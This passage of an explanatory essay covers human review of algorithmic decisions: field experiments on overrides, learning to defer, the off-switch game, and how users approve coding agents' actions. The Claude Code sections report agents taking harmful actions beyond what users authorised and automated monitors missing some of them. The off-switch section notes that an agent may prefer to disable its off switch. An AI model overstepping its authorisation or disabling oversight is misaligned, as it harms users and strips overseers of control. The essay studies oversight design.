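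Reviewers can also be too cautious. In experiments described in *Use and misuse of information* (2016), forecasters knew how much past promotions had raised sales on average, but other details about the products distracted them from this figure, and they underestimated the effect of the promotions.

### Merchants' overrides

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha measured how overrides affected profit at an American car-parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). The retailer's algorithm recommended removing underperforming products from particular shops. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some shops and ignored them in others,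 which were chosen at random.

The overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. The buyers kept too many mature and declining products, either because they overestimated future sales or because they disliked removing them. But for new products, their overrides raised profit by more than 23%, which means the algorithm had been over-cautious. New products have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but the buyers could ask suppliers how a part was selling to car dealers, who handle repairs while cars are under warranty.

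In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants adjusted the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm instead of overriding its decisions. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that this raised profit by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone.

In the appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, for every 100 units by which the merchants changed a forecast, demand differed from the original forecast by about 87 units in the same direction, well above the 50 needed for the changes to help. Their average change was only 0.32 units, so they weren't correcting a directional bias. The gains seem to have come from information about particular products that the merchants had and the algorithm lacked.

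As in the earlier experiment, the merchants improved forecasts most for new products, reducing the average squared error by about 60%. They hardly changed it for established products. About two thirds of the net profit gain came from the 10% of products with the highest gross margins, and the merchants' changes reduced profit on some low-margin products.

Adjusting forecasts may have worked better than overriding decisions because it separated beliefs from preferences. The merchants supplied what they knew about demand, and the algorithm still weighed the costs. But the earlier experiment covered only products that the algorithm wanted to remove, so the difference in results could have other causes.

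### Price cuts at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. Zalando's algorithm sets discounts separately for each country. Category managers, who specialise in one type of clothing, can lower the algorithm's prices but not raise them, and they propose the same discount for every country.

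The first experiment covered about 33,000 products for which Zalando's software predicted that overrides would do relatively badly. The company blocked the overrides for randomly chosen groups of these products without telling the managers. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. That percentage is probably so large because the baseline profit was small, with losses on some products offsetting profits on others.

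In the second experiment, Zalando blocked all overrides for randomly chosen groups across its whole range. On the products where managers had wanted a lower price, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the half of the overrides that the software rated higher reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to raise profit, but not statistically significantly. These results suggest that managers made both good and bad price cuts, and that the software could partly predict which were good.

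A needless price cut is over-cautious, because the manager has underestimated what customers would pay. But some of the cuts may have cleared stock that Zalando would otherwise have had to sell even more cheaply at the end of the season, and experiments of about two weeks each would miss that benefit. Either way, managers who can only lower prices can correct an algorithm that is too optimistic about demand, but not one that is too pessimistic.

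### Hiring and bail

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether an applicant had scored in the top, middle or bottom group but could still hire whomever they liked. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, reports that testing made new employees stay about 15% longer on average.

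Managers who appeared to overrule the test more often than others with similar applicants made worse hires on average. This suggests any private information they had did not make up for their mistakes. Their main duty was to fill vacancies, so some may have cared more about speed than about how long their hires would stay. These errors had no single direction, because a manager who picks the wrong applicant is too optimistic about one person and too pessimistic about another.

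In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, which a court would miss if it looked only at the average effect of overrides. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

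### Too much trust and too little

*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, finds evidence of both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is more accurate than the alternative.

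Barot describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Clinicians who saw a machine-learning system's recommendations did about as well as those who did not, and both groups did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, the clinicians who saw its recommendations did worse than those who did not.

Reviewers who accept nearly everything leave the agent's bias in place, whether that bias is over-optimism or over-caution. Barot gives the example of SCHUFA, a German company whose credit scores banks use. Bank employees formally made the lending decisions, but they systematically followed the scores. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the scoring itself amounted to an automated decision.

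Barot also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which bad advice made doctors' diagnoses worse whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person, so deference to machines may not be the whole explanation. Reviewers might therefore be more independent if they formed their own view before seeing the agent's.

When algorithm aversion leads a reviewer to reject the agent's estimate, the reviewer's own bias replaces the agent's. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose human forecasts instead, even though the human error rate was up to twice as high.

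In lending, the mistakes people see are mostly defaults. An over-optimistic agent will therefore lose its reviewers' trust, and they may start refusing good borrowers along with bad ones. An over-cautious agent makes few visible mistakes, so reviewers are likely to keep trusting it. If this is right, aversion pushes lending towards caution, while automation bias preserves any caution the agent already has. The experiments Barot describes did not test this directly.

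A chatbot can also influence a reviewer's own forecasts. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (*Harvard Business Review*, 2025) describe an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast the price of Nvidia shares one month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and made worse forecasts than those who had talked to colleagues.

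This experiment used only one company's shares, which had risen sharply in the preceding years, so it does not show that chatbots make people too optimistic in general. But if an agent and its reviewer both rely on similar language models, they are more likely to err in the same direction, and the reviewer will correct less of the agent's bias.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains.

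Comparison with the better of the two is demanding, because organisations often don't know in advance which is better, and the higher of two measured scores tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they cover older systems than those in use now. The field experiments described above tested forecasting, pricing and scoring software, not language-model agents, so they do not fill this gap.

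### When a better-informed reviewer makes decisions worse

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows that adding a person can make decisions worse even if that person interprets all the evidence correctly. In Xu's model, an organisation sees an algorithm's prediction and then either acts on it or lets a person decide. The person has extra information but may weigh gains and losses differently, and so may have a different threshold for acting.

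Suppose the lender's threshold is 10%, but its loan officer fears blame for defaults and uses 5%, so they disagree about borrowers whose risk is between 5% and 10%. The agent estimates an applicant's risk at 4%, which is correct given what it knows. If the lender makes the loan without a review, it expects to earn 6. If the officer interviews the applicant and decides, the lender's profit depends on how much the officer learns.

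| What the officer learns | Risk after the interview | Officer lends | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | Always | 6.0 |
| A little | 3.5% or 4.5%, equally likely | Always | 6.0 |
| A moderate amount | 2% or 6%, equally likely | Only at 2% | 4.0 |
| A lot | 1% (80% of the time) or 16% (20%) | Only at 1% | 7.2 |

An officer who learns a moderate amount refuses applicants with a 6% risk, although the lender would earn 4 on each. One who learns a lot refuses only applicants the lender would also refuse.

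Xu proves that letting the person decide is better than acting on the prediction only if the person's information could lead to either decision and the organisation would agree with both decisions if it knew what the person knows. In the example, this means one of the two possible risks must be below 5% and the other above 10%. Unless the person has the same threshold as the organisation or can sometimes learn the outcome for certain, letting the person decide makes the result worse for some predictions.

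The direction of the officer's bias determines where it can do harm. The cautious officer can do harm only when the agent would have lent. When the agent would have refused, this officer lends only if the risk turns out to be below 5%, and the lender would want those loans. An officer with a growth bonus and a 15% threshold can do harm only when the agent would have refused.

Xu also shows that giving a biased reviewer a prediction can be worse than giving them none. Suppose the average applicant has an 8% risk, which a good interview lowers to 4% and a bad one raises to 16%. With no agent, a cautious loan officer lends after every good interview, and the lender earns an average of 4 per applicant. Now suppose an agent correctly scores two thirds of applicants at 6% and the rest at 12%. A good interview lowers the 12% group's risk only to about 6%, so the officer refuses everyone in that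 group, and the lender's average profit falls to about 3.2.

An organisation might therefore do better by withholding some of the algorithm's information from a biased reviewer. But Xu notes that reviewers might realise this and stop trusting the algorithm. The model also assumes that the organisation knows the reviewer's threshold and how informative the reviewer's knowledge is. In practice, the organisation would have to estimate both.

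### What a reviewer can see in a single case

A reviewer who examines one case can notice a fact the agent lacks, such as a supplier's report that a new part is selling well, or an input that is clearly wrong. A directional bias is much harder to notice. Suppose an agent that overstates every risk by 3 points estimates an 11% risk of default for a loan applicant whose true risk is 8%. The loan officer finds a steady income and one late payment, which are as consistent with 11% as with 8%. If the officer approves the loan, the borrower will probably repay it whichever figure is right.

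Experience helps loan officers only slowly, because luck can hide a 3-point bias in an officer's first 100 loans. An officer who checks only the agent's approvals also never sees the applicants it wrongly refuses. To find the bias, the lender would have to combine the results of many officers' loans, including some to applicants the agent would have refused.

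## Deciding which cases go to a person

Reviewers often do worse than the agent they check, and their time is limited, so an organisation has to choose which cases they see. Deferral means the agent refers a case to a person instead of deciding it.

### What a referral is worth

Suppose the lender's agent correctly estimates a 10% risk of default for a group of applicants. On average, the lender earns nothing whether it lends to them or refuses them. A loan officer who interviews them can split them into two equal groups, one with a 4% risk and one with a 16% risk. Lending only to the first group earns 6 on half of the applicants, or 3 per application, so the interviews are worthwhile if each costs less than 3.

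A review is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. This happens when the interviews provide no new information, so everyone stays at 10%, or when an interview only moves an applicant from 2% to 1% or 3%.

Now suppose an interview is equally likely to move any applicant's risk up or down by 6 percentage points. An applicant at 8% earns the lender 2 without a review. With one, half of such applicants turn out to have a 2% risk and earn 8 each, and the lender refuses the other half. The average is 4, so the review is worth 2. For an estimate of p% near the threshold, the general formula is

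value of a review = 3 − 0.5 × |p − 10|.

If an interview costs 2, the lender should refer applicants between 8% and 12% and let the agent decide the rest. This band contains 4,000 of the 20,000 applicants from the first section, and referring them raises the expected profit from 50,000 to 52,000 after paying for the interviews.

If the officers have time for only 2,000 interviews, the lender should narrow the band to 9–11%, where reviews are worth most. It would choose the same band if the officers had unlimited time but each interview cost 2.5, so a shortage of reviewers has the same effect as a higher cost per review. All these figures assume that the officer interprets the interview correctly and uses the lender's threshold.

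### Learning to defer

A fixed band depends only on the agent's estimate, so it treats the reviewer as equally useful for every case with the same score, which is often wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of skin cancer. A fixed band would refer these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

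Madras and colleagues proposed training the model to reduce the errors of the whole system, including the reviewer's, and called this learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all mistakes are equally serious and referral carries no penalty, the best rule is to refer a case when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. If referral does carry a penalty, the expert's advantage has to be large enough to offset it.

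One method adds "refer" to the list of answers the model can give. Training rewards the model for putting weight on the correct answer, and also for putting weight on "refer" when the expert was right. Suppose a certain kind of scan shows disease 70% of the time, and the radiologist is right about 80% of such scans. The ideal weights are proportional to 0.7 for "disease", 0.3 for "healthy" and 0.8 for "refer". Dividing by their total of 1.8 gives 39%, 17% and 44%, so the model refers the scan.

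A simpler approach is to train the model alone, estimate how often the expert is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to handle every case. Suppose a loan officer judges self-employed applicants almost perfectly but salaried ones badly. A simple formula fitted to everyone may do badly on both groups, while one fitted only to salaried applicants could do well on the cases the officer judges badly.

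Their own method has a similar limit. They prove that it finds the best rule if the model can learn every possible rule. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), when the model is more limited, this type of training is not guaranteed to find a perfect division of work between the model and the expert, even if the model could learn one.

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on records of American criminal defendants and of patients, using simulated reviewers. One reviewer had information that the model lacked, but was less accurate overall because the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. Together, the model and the reviewer still did better than either alone, because the model learned to refer more older defendants and fewer younger ones. A fixed band could not have done this, since it doesn't take age into account. Real reviewers' weaknesses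 may be harder for a model to learn, or may change.

The method also needs past cases with both the expert's decision and the true outcome. A lender sees whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans (the problem of selective labels), so it can't easily learn how good its officers are at deciding whom to refuse.

### When the score that triggers review is wrong

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give a formula for when a person should accept an agent's answer without checking it. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, a review costs λ, and the reviewer is right with probability a. The person should accept the answer if the agent's confidence is at least

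a − λ/(1 + β).

If a reviewer is right 95% of the time, and we assign a loss of 0.2 to each review and 3 to each mistake, the agent should send a case to the reviewer when its confidence is below about 88%. This cut-off is right only if the agent's confidence is calibrated. If the agent is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, those cases skip review even though 40% of them are wrong.

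The lender has the same problem. An agent that understates every risk by 3 points reports a true 10% risk as 7%. This is below the 8–12% review band, so the agent approves the loan without a review, although reviews are most useful in cases like this. It instead refers applicants whose true risk is 11–15%.

| Agent | True risk of referred applicants | Profit without referral | Profit with referral |
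|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 8–12% | 50,000 | 52,000 |
| Understates risk by 3 points | 11–15% | 45,500 | 47,500 |

Referral adds 2,000 in both cases, so the bias costs the lender 4,500 with or without referral. An over-cautious agent that overstates risk by 3 points reports the applicant's true 10% risk as 13% and refuses the applicant without a review.

Widening the band to 5–15% would catch the true 10% cases whether the agent's estimates were too high or too low, but would require 10,000 interviews instead of 4,000. Language-model agents would need a very wide band, since their estimates of success on coding tasks can be tens of percentage points too high.

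Learning to defer avoids the problem only if the training data reveal the bias. If default rates rise after training, the agent will misjudge both the risk and which cases to refer to a person.

### Triggers that don't depend on the score

An organisation can also refer cases for reasons unrelated to the agent's estimate, the simplest of which is size. For a loan ten times as large, the interview in the first example is worth 30 instead of 3 but costs about the same. The lender can therefore afford to check large loans even when the agent reports a risk well away from the threshold.

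Another criterion is whether an action can be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company applies this criterion to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check, because the user can undo the edits. A second model checks riskier actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, and blocks those that would destroy data or send it to outside systems. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

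The second model receives the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to classify an unsafe action as safe. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

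Unfamiliar cases can also go to a person. For example, a lender might refer every applicant from a trade in which it has made fewer than 50 loans. It should count the loans in its own records rather than rely on the agent's confidence score, which can be very high even for cases unlike any in the agent's training data.

Rules that delegate whole categories of cases can send some of them to the wrong decision-maker. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies people who delegate by category because they can't tell the cases within a category apart. Suppose a manager sees only the size of each loan. Among small loans, the agent is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones, who make up a fifth of the total. Its overall accuracy on small loans is 88%, so the manager prefers it to an officer who is right 85% of the time. The agent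 then also decides the self-employed cases, which the officer would have judged much better.

These triggers don't catch a small bias on ordinary loans. The agent could understate the risk of thousands of standard loans by 3 points, and no person would review them because no single loan is large, irreversible or unusual enough.

### The off-switch game

In the discussion so far, the organisation has chosen the referral rule. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have its own reason to let a person stop it. The agent tries to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide.

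Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If a person always stops bad actions and allows good ones, waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent gains 4 by waiting, for the same reason that the lender gained 3 from an interview. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than acting, and that it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

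The proof assumes that the person judges every action correctly. If the person approves every good action but catches only a share c of the bad ones, waiting is worth 2 + 4c, so a person who catches half of them makes waiting worth 4. If the person might also block good actions, waiting can be worse than acting. When the person is right 60% of the time about good and bad actions alike, waiting is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, the same as acting. If the person is less reliable than that, the agent should act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the child switch it off.

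They also derive a formula for an agent whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × k.

Here r is the average increase in the chance of approval for each extra unit of value, and k is the chance that the person overrides the agent's best guess. If the person approves at random, r is zero and the agent gains nothing by waiting. If the agent has no uncertainty, σ is zero, and any chance of a mistaken override is a reason not to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that with an imperfectly rational person, the agent leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

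The original game also assumes that waiting does not reduce the payoff. If it does, and the action has a 60% chance of being good, an agent with a perfect judge should wait when the delay reduces the payoff by less than 0.4 × 10 = 4. An overconfident agent that puts the chance at 99% calculates a gain from waiting of only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so it acts whenever the delay would reduce the payoff by more than that. The referral band has the same weakness.

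Making an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it wait more often but also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Too much uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which an agent that is too certain has no reason to defer and one that is too uncertain is inefficient.

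This applies only to an agent that tries to serve the person and treats the person's decision as evidence. An agent that is certain of a wrong objective has no such reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that if the agent has another way to learn what the person wants, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and then decide for itself.

### How people approve agents' actions

Coding agents show how far real reviewers are from the perfect judge. Many of these agents ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Users may be careless, or nearly all the commands may be safe. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to pay more attention when a single decision covers a whole piece of work.

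Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request per session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed only 6 that testers had refused. In the off-switch example, a judge who catches 13.6% of bad actions makes waiting worth about 2.5, so the agent should act at once if the delay reduces that value by more than about 0.5.

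The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than most users do. Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in showing that its automated check was safer. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the check might do worse on ambiguous ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

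Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But Anthropic didn't assign users to these modes at random, and a model graded the harm.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that this fatigue can make an agent that refers every action to a person less safe than one that refers fewer. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a filter picks out 20 actions that include 8 of the dangerous ones. A person who reviews all 200 and catches 5% of the dangerous actions will catch 0.5 on average, while a person who reviews only the 20 and catches 17% will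 catch about 1.4. Even a rested reviewer misses most of the dangerous actions, so fatigue can't be the main problem.

Part of the trouble may be what the requests contain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

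In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust. An agent trained on such approvals could learn that people want actions they never really considered. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise a similar concern about training on poor oversight, and argue that people who rely on agents for long periods lose the skills needed to check them.

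Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate pauses at important points, making displays clearer, and rotating reviewers before they tire. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh say a reviewer needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and be able to intervene in time. They note that an agent loses much of its value if people have to review every action.

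*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the commercial agents it evaluated often make users choose between frequent permission requests and an automated reviewer that they have little or no control over. A possible middle course is for users to approve a plan and then watch the agent carry it out. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. However, an agent can depart from its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers tend to assume it won't.

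### When delegation is rational despite misalignment

If people catch so few errors, an organisation may do better by leaving more decisions to the agent, even if the agent's objectives differ somewhat from the organisation's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is rational, and distinguishes delegating any decision that might arise from delegating only certain kinds.

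Even if the agent shares the organisation's objectives, delegating every decision to it requires what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust. Whenever the organisation learns that the agent expects an option to be worth at least some amount, it must also expect the option to be worth at least that amount. A lender that knows its agent understates risk by 3 points does not have total trust, because if the agent expects a loan to earn at least 8, the lender expects it to earn only 5 to 7. Herrmann and colleagues prove that when objectives differ as well, the organisation must agree with the agent's ranking of the available actions once it knows the agent's beliefs and preferences. Few organisations could meet that condition.

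An organisation can justify delegating a kind of decision to an agent if the agent does better on average than the organisation would without it. The lender's 20,000 applicants have an average risk of 10%, so if it couldn't tell them apart, it would earn nothing whether it lent to all of them or to none. The agent that understates risk by 3 points earns 45,500. The lender should therefore use this agent, despite its bias, until something better is available.

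Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent may have access to better options, and they call this access "reach". In their example, Alice can be offered any of three boxes with uncertain contents, and she opens one only if she expects not to lose. Bob has the same beliefs, objectives and rule, but he can also be offered two better boxes.

| Box | Possible payoffs, equally likely | Average payoff if opened | Opened? | Who has access |
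|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | Bob |

If each available box is equally likely, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.9. She should delegate to him even if he keeps a fee of up to 1.23, although the fee means their interests differ. But Bob's access to more boxes can also make delegation worse. If he would open one of the extra boxes for his own benefit and Alice would lose 20 as a result, she should keep the choice herself.

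An organisation rarely knows an agent's objectives, accuracy and reach this precisely. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that it could learn about the agent by sometimes delegating and sometimes not, just as the lender explores by testing new groups of borrowers. This works for small, repeated decisions but is much less useful when a single mistake could do great damage, for example if the agent can change the system that holds all the lender's accounts.

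## Monitoring and correcting bias across many decisions

To find a small bias that affects thousands of ordinary decisions, an organisation has to compare its agent's estimates with actual outcomes across many cases.

### Why single cases reveal so little

Suppose the lender's agent puts a borrower's risk of default at 10%, and we want to know whether the true risk is 10% or 13%. A default multiplies the odds in favour of 13% by 13/10, or 1.3, and a repayment multiplies them by 87/90, or about 0.97, so either outcome is only weak evidence.

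Over many loans, these small clues add up. The number of loans needed to detect a 3-point error is about

(2.8 × √(0.1 × 0.9) / 0.03)² = 784.

The square root is the standard deviation of a single result, and 0.03 is the bias. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real bias.

If the agent gives 784 borrowers a 10% chance of default, the lender should expect about 78 defaults and investigate if there are 95 or more, or 61 or fewer. Detecting a 1-point bias takes about 7,100 loans, nine times as many, while detecting a 6-point bias takes 196. Because a recession can distort many results at once, the lender should also check that an error persists over several periods.

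People asked to oversee an AI often check its decisions one at a time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many checked every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning where the AI was weak and looking for errors there.

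### An audit of signed errors

The lender should start by recording each estimate before acting on it, along with the threshold, the agent's version and the recommended decision. It should do this for refusals as well as approvals. Without this record, staff might later compare outcomes with scores from a newer version of the agent that was trained on those outcomes.

Once the outcomes are known, the lender calculates signed errors (outcome minus estimate, keeping the plus or minus sign). It should average them separately for each segment and period. If the agent's scores are 3 points too low for salaried borrowers and 3 points too high for self-employed ones, the errors could average to zero overall. But more comparisons produce more false alarms. With ten segments and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 40% chance of at least one. Cutting the rate to 0.5% per segment lowers that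 chance to about 5%, but raises the number of loans needed in each segment from 784 to about 1,330.

The lender also has to wait until every loan in the comparison has reached the end of its term. A borrower can default after three months, but a two-year loan counts as repaid only after two years. If the lender counts each loan as soon as it knows the result, the early figures will consist mostly of defaults and make the agent look too optimistic.

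If an agent overstates every applicant's risk, the lender can detect the error from approved loans, because fewer borrowers will default than the agent predicted. But the lender doesn't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. To detect an error that affects only those applicants, it must approve a small random sample of them.

Suppose it samples applicants with scores between 10% and 14%. Detecting a 3-point error takes about 920 loans, or roughly a quarter of the applicants in that range among the usual 20,000. If the scores are right, these loans lose 2 each on average, so the check costs about 1,840. If the agent overstates these applicants' risk by 3 points, their true risk averages 9% and the sample earns about 920. It also exposes a bias that costs the lender 4,500 for every 20,000 applicants. Software should choose the sample at random,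 because loan officers would tend to pick the applicants who seemed most convincing.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a different kind of sampling, in which people review a representative subset of decisions after they take effect. These reviews can uncover incorrect inputs or inconsistent treatment, but reading a refused loan application won't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

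The lender should also count overrides in each direction. If officers turn 300 approvals into refusals and only 20 refusals into approvals, either the agent is too bold or the officers are too cautious. To find out which, the lender can block a random share of the 300 refusals, as Zalando did with its managers' price cuts, make those loans, and see whether more than 10% of the borrowers default. It may need hundreds of these loans before the answer is clear.

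A low override rate is just as ambiguous. An audit cited by the EDPS found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could mean the system is very good or that police rarely question it. It is easier to tell which if reviewers record their own estimate before seeing the agent's.

Organizations can also check reviewers by giving them cases with known answers. In airport security, software adds fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and shows screeners which ones they missed. A lender could mix old applications with known outcomes into its loan officers' work and measure whether each officer's estimates tend to be too high or too low.

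If the audit finds that the scores are wrong, the lender should recalibrate them. If the scores are right but the threshold no longer matches the gains and losses, the lender should change the threshold. Different people should be responsible for the different steps.

| Step | Who should own it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Record estimates | The team that runs the agent | It controls the software and can keep a permanent log |
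| Compare signed errors | A validation team outside the lending business | Its pay doesn't depend on how many loans the lender makes |
| Sample would-be refusals | A risk committee | A lending manager would be reluctant to take the blame for the losses |
| Track overrides | The validation team | Reviewers shouldn't assess their own work |
| Recalibrate scores | The developers, with the validation team's approval | They know the model but may want to defend it |
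| Change the threshold | The executive responsible for profits and losses | The right threshold depends on what gains and losses are worth |

This division fits the principle of "effective challenge" in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The people who question a model should have the expertise to do so, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed. Internal auditors check that this process works but don't repeat it.

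### How a correction can overshoot

An error measured over 784 loans is uncertain by about 1.1 points in either direction. If the agent's true biases have a standard deviation of 2 points, the shrinkage formula gives the measurement a weight of about 0.78, so a measured error of 3 points justifies a correction of about 2.3 points. Correcting by the full 3 points is especially risky when the lender picked the segment with the largest measured error, because of the optimizer's curse.

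Delays can also cause a lender to correct the same error twice. Suppose it finds in January that the agent's risk estimates are 3 points too low, and adds 3 points. The April report still covers loans made under the old estimates, so it shows the same error. If the lender adds another 3 points, the agent will overstate every risk by 3 points and refuse good borrowers. To avoid this, the validation team should apply the current correction to the old estimates before measuring the remaining error.

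Two teams can overcorrect if each adjusts for the same bias. If developers add the missing 3 points to the agent's risk estimates while the credit manager lowers the threshold from 10% to 7%, the agent will refuse everyone with a true risk above 7% rather than 10%.

### Reference-class forecasting

A signed-error audit needs hundreds of similar decisions, but a hospital trust may build only one hospital in a generation. The trust can instead use reference-class forecasting. It collects data on past projects of the same type elsewhere, calculates how far each one's final cost exceeded its estimate, and raises its own estimate accordingly.

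The consultancy Oxford Global Projects compiled such figures for the UK Department for Transport in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020). It compared final costs with the estimates at the time of the full business case and left the most extreme results out of the averages.

| Type of project | Number of projects | Median cost overrun | Average cost overrun | Overrun that 80% of projects did not exceed |
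|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 30% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 22% | 47% |
| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 42% | 50% |
| Land and property | 48 | −4% | −4% | 11% |

If a railway is estimated to cost £100 million, a budget of £119 million has an even chance of being enough, and £160 million has an 80% chance. The average cost would be £130 million. A government that pays for many projects should plan on the average, since savings on some will offset overruns on others. The median would be misleading for IT, where a typical project costs what was expected but a few cost far more. Land purchases tended to cost slightly less than estimated, so raising those estimates would make the forecasts too cautious.

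*The Green Book* (2026), which sets the current rules for UK government departments, requires officials who assess a proposal to raise its estimated costs and duration and lower its estimated benefits. They should base the size of these adjustments on their organisation's average past errors, or on those of similar bodies. They reduce the adjustments in proportion as they plan ways to prevent particular risks.

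The Green Book gives no instructions for departments that tend to overestimate costs or underestimate benefits. It therefore addresses bias in only one direction, although the land figures show that the direction can vary.

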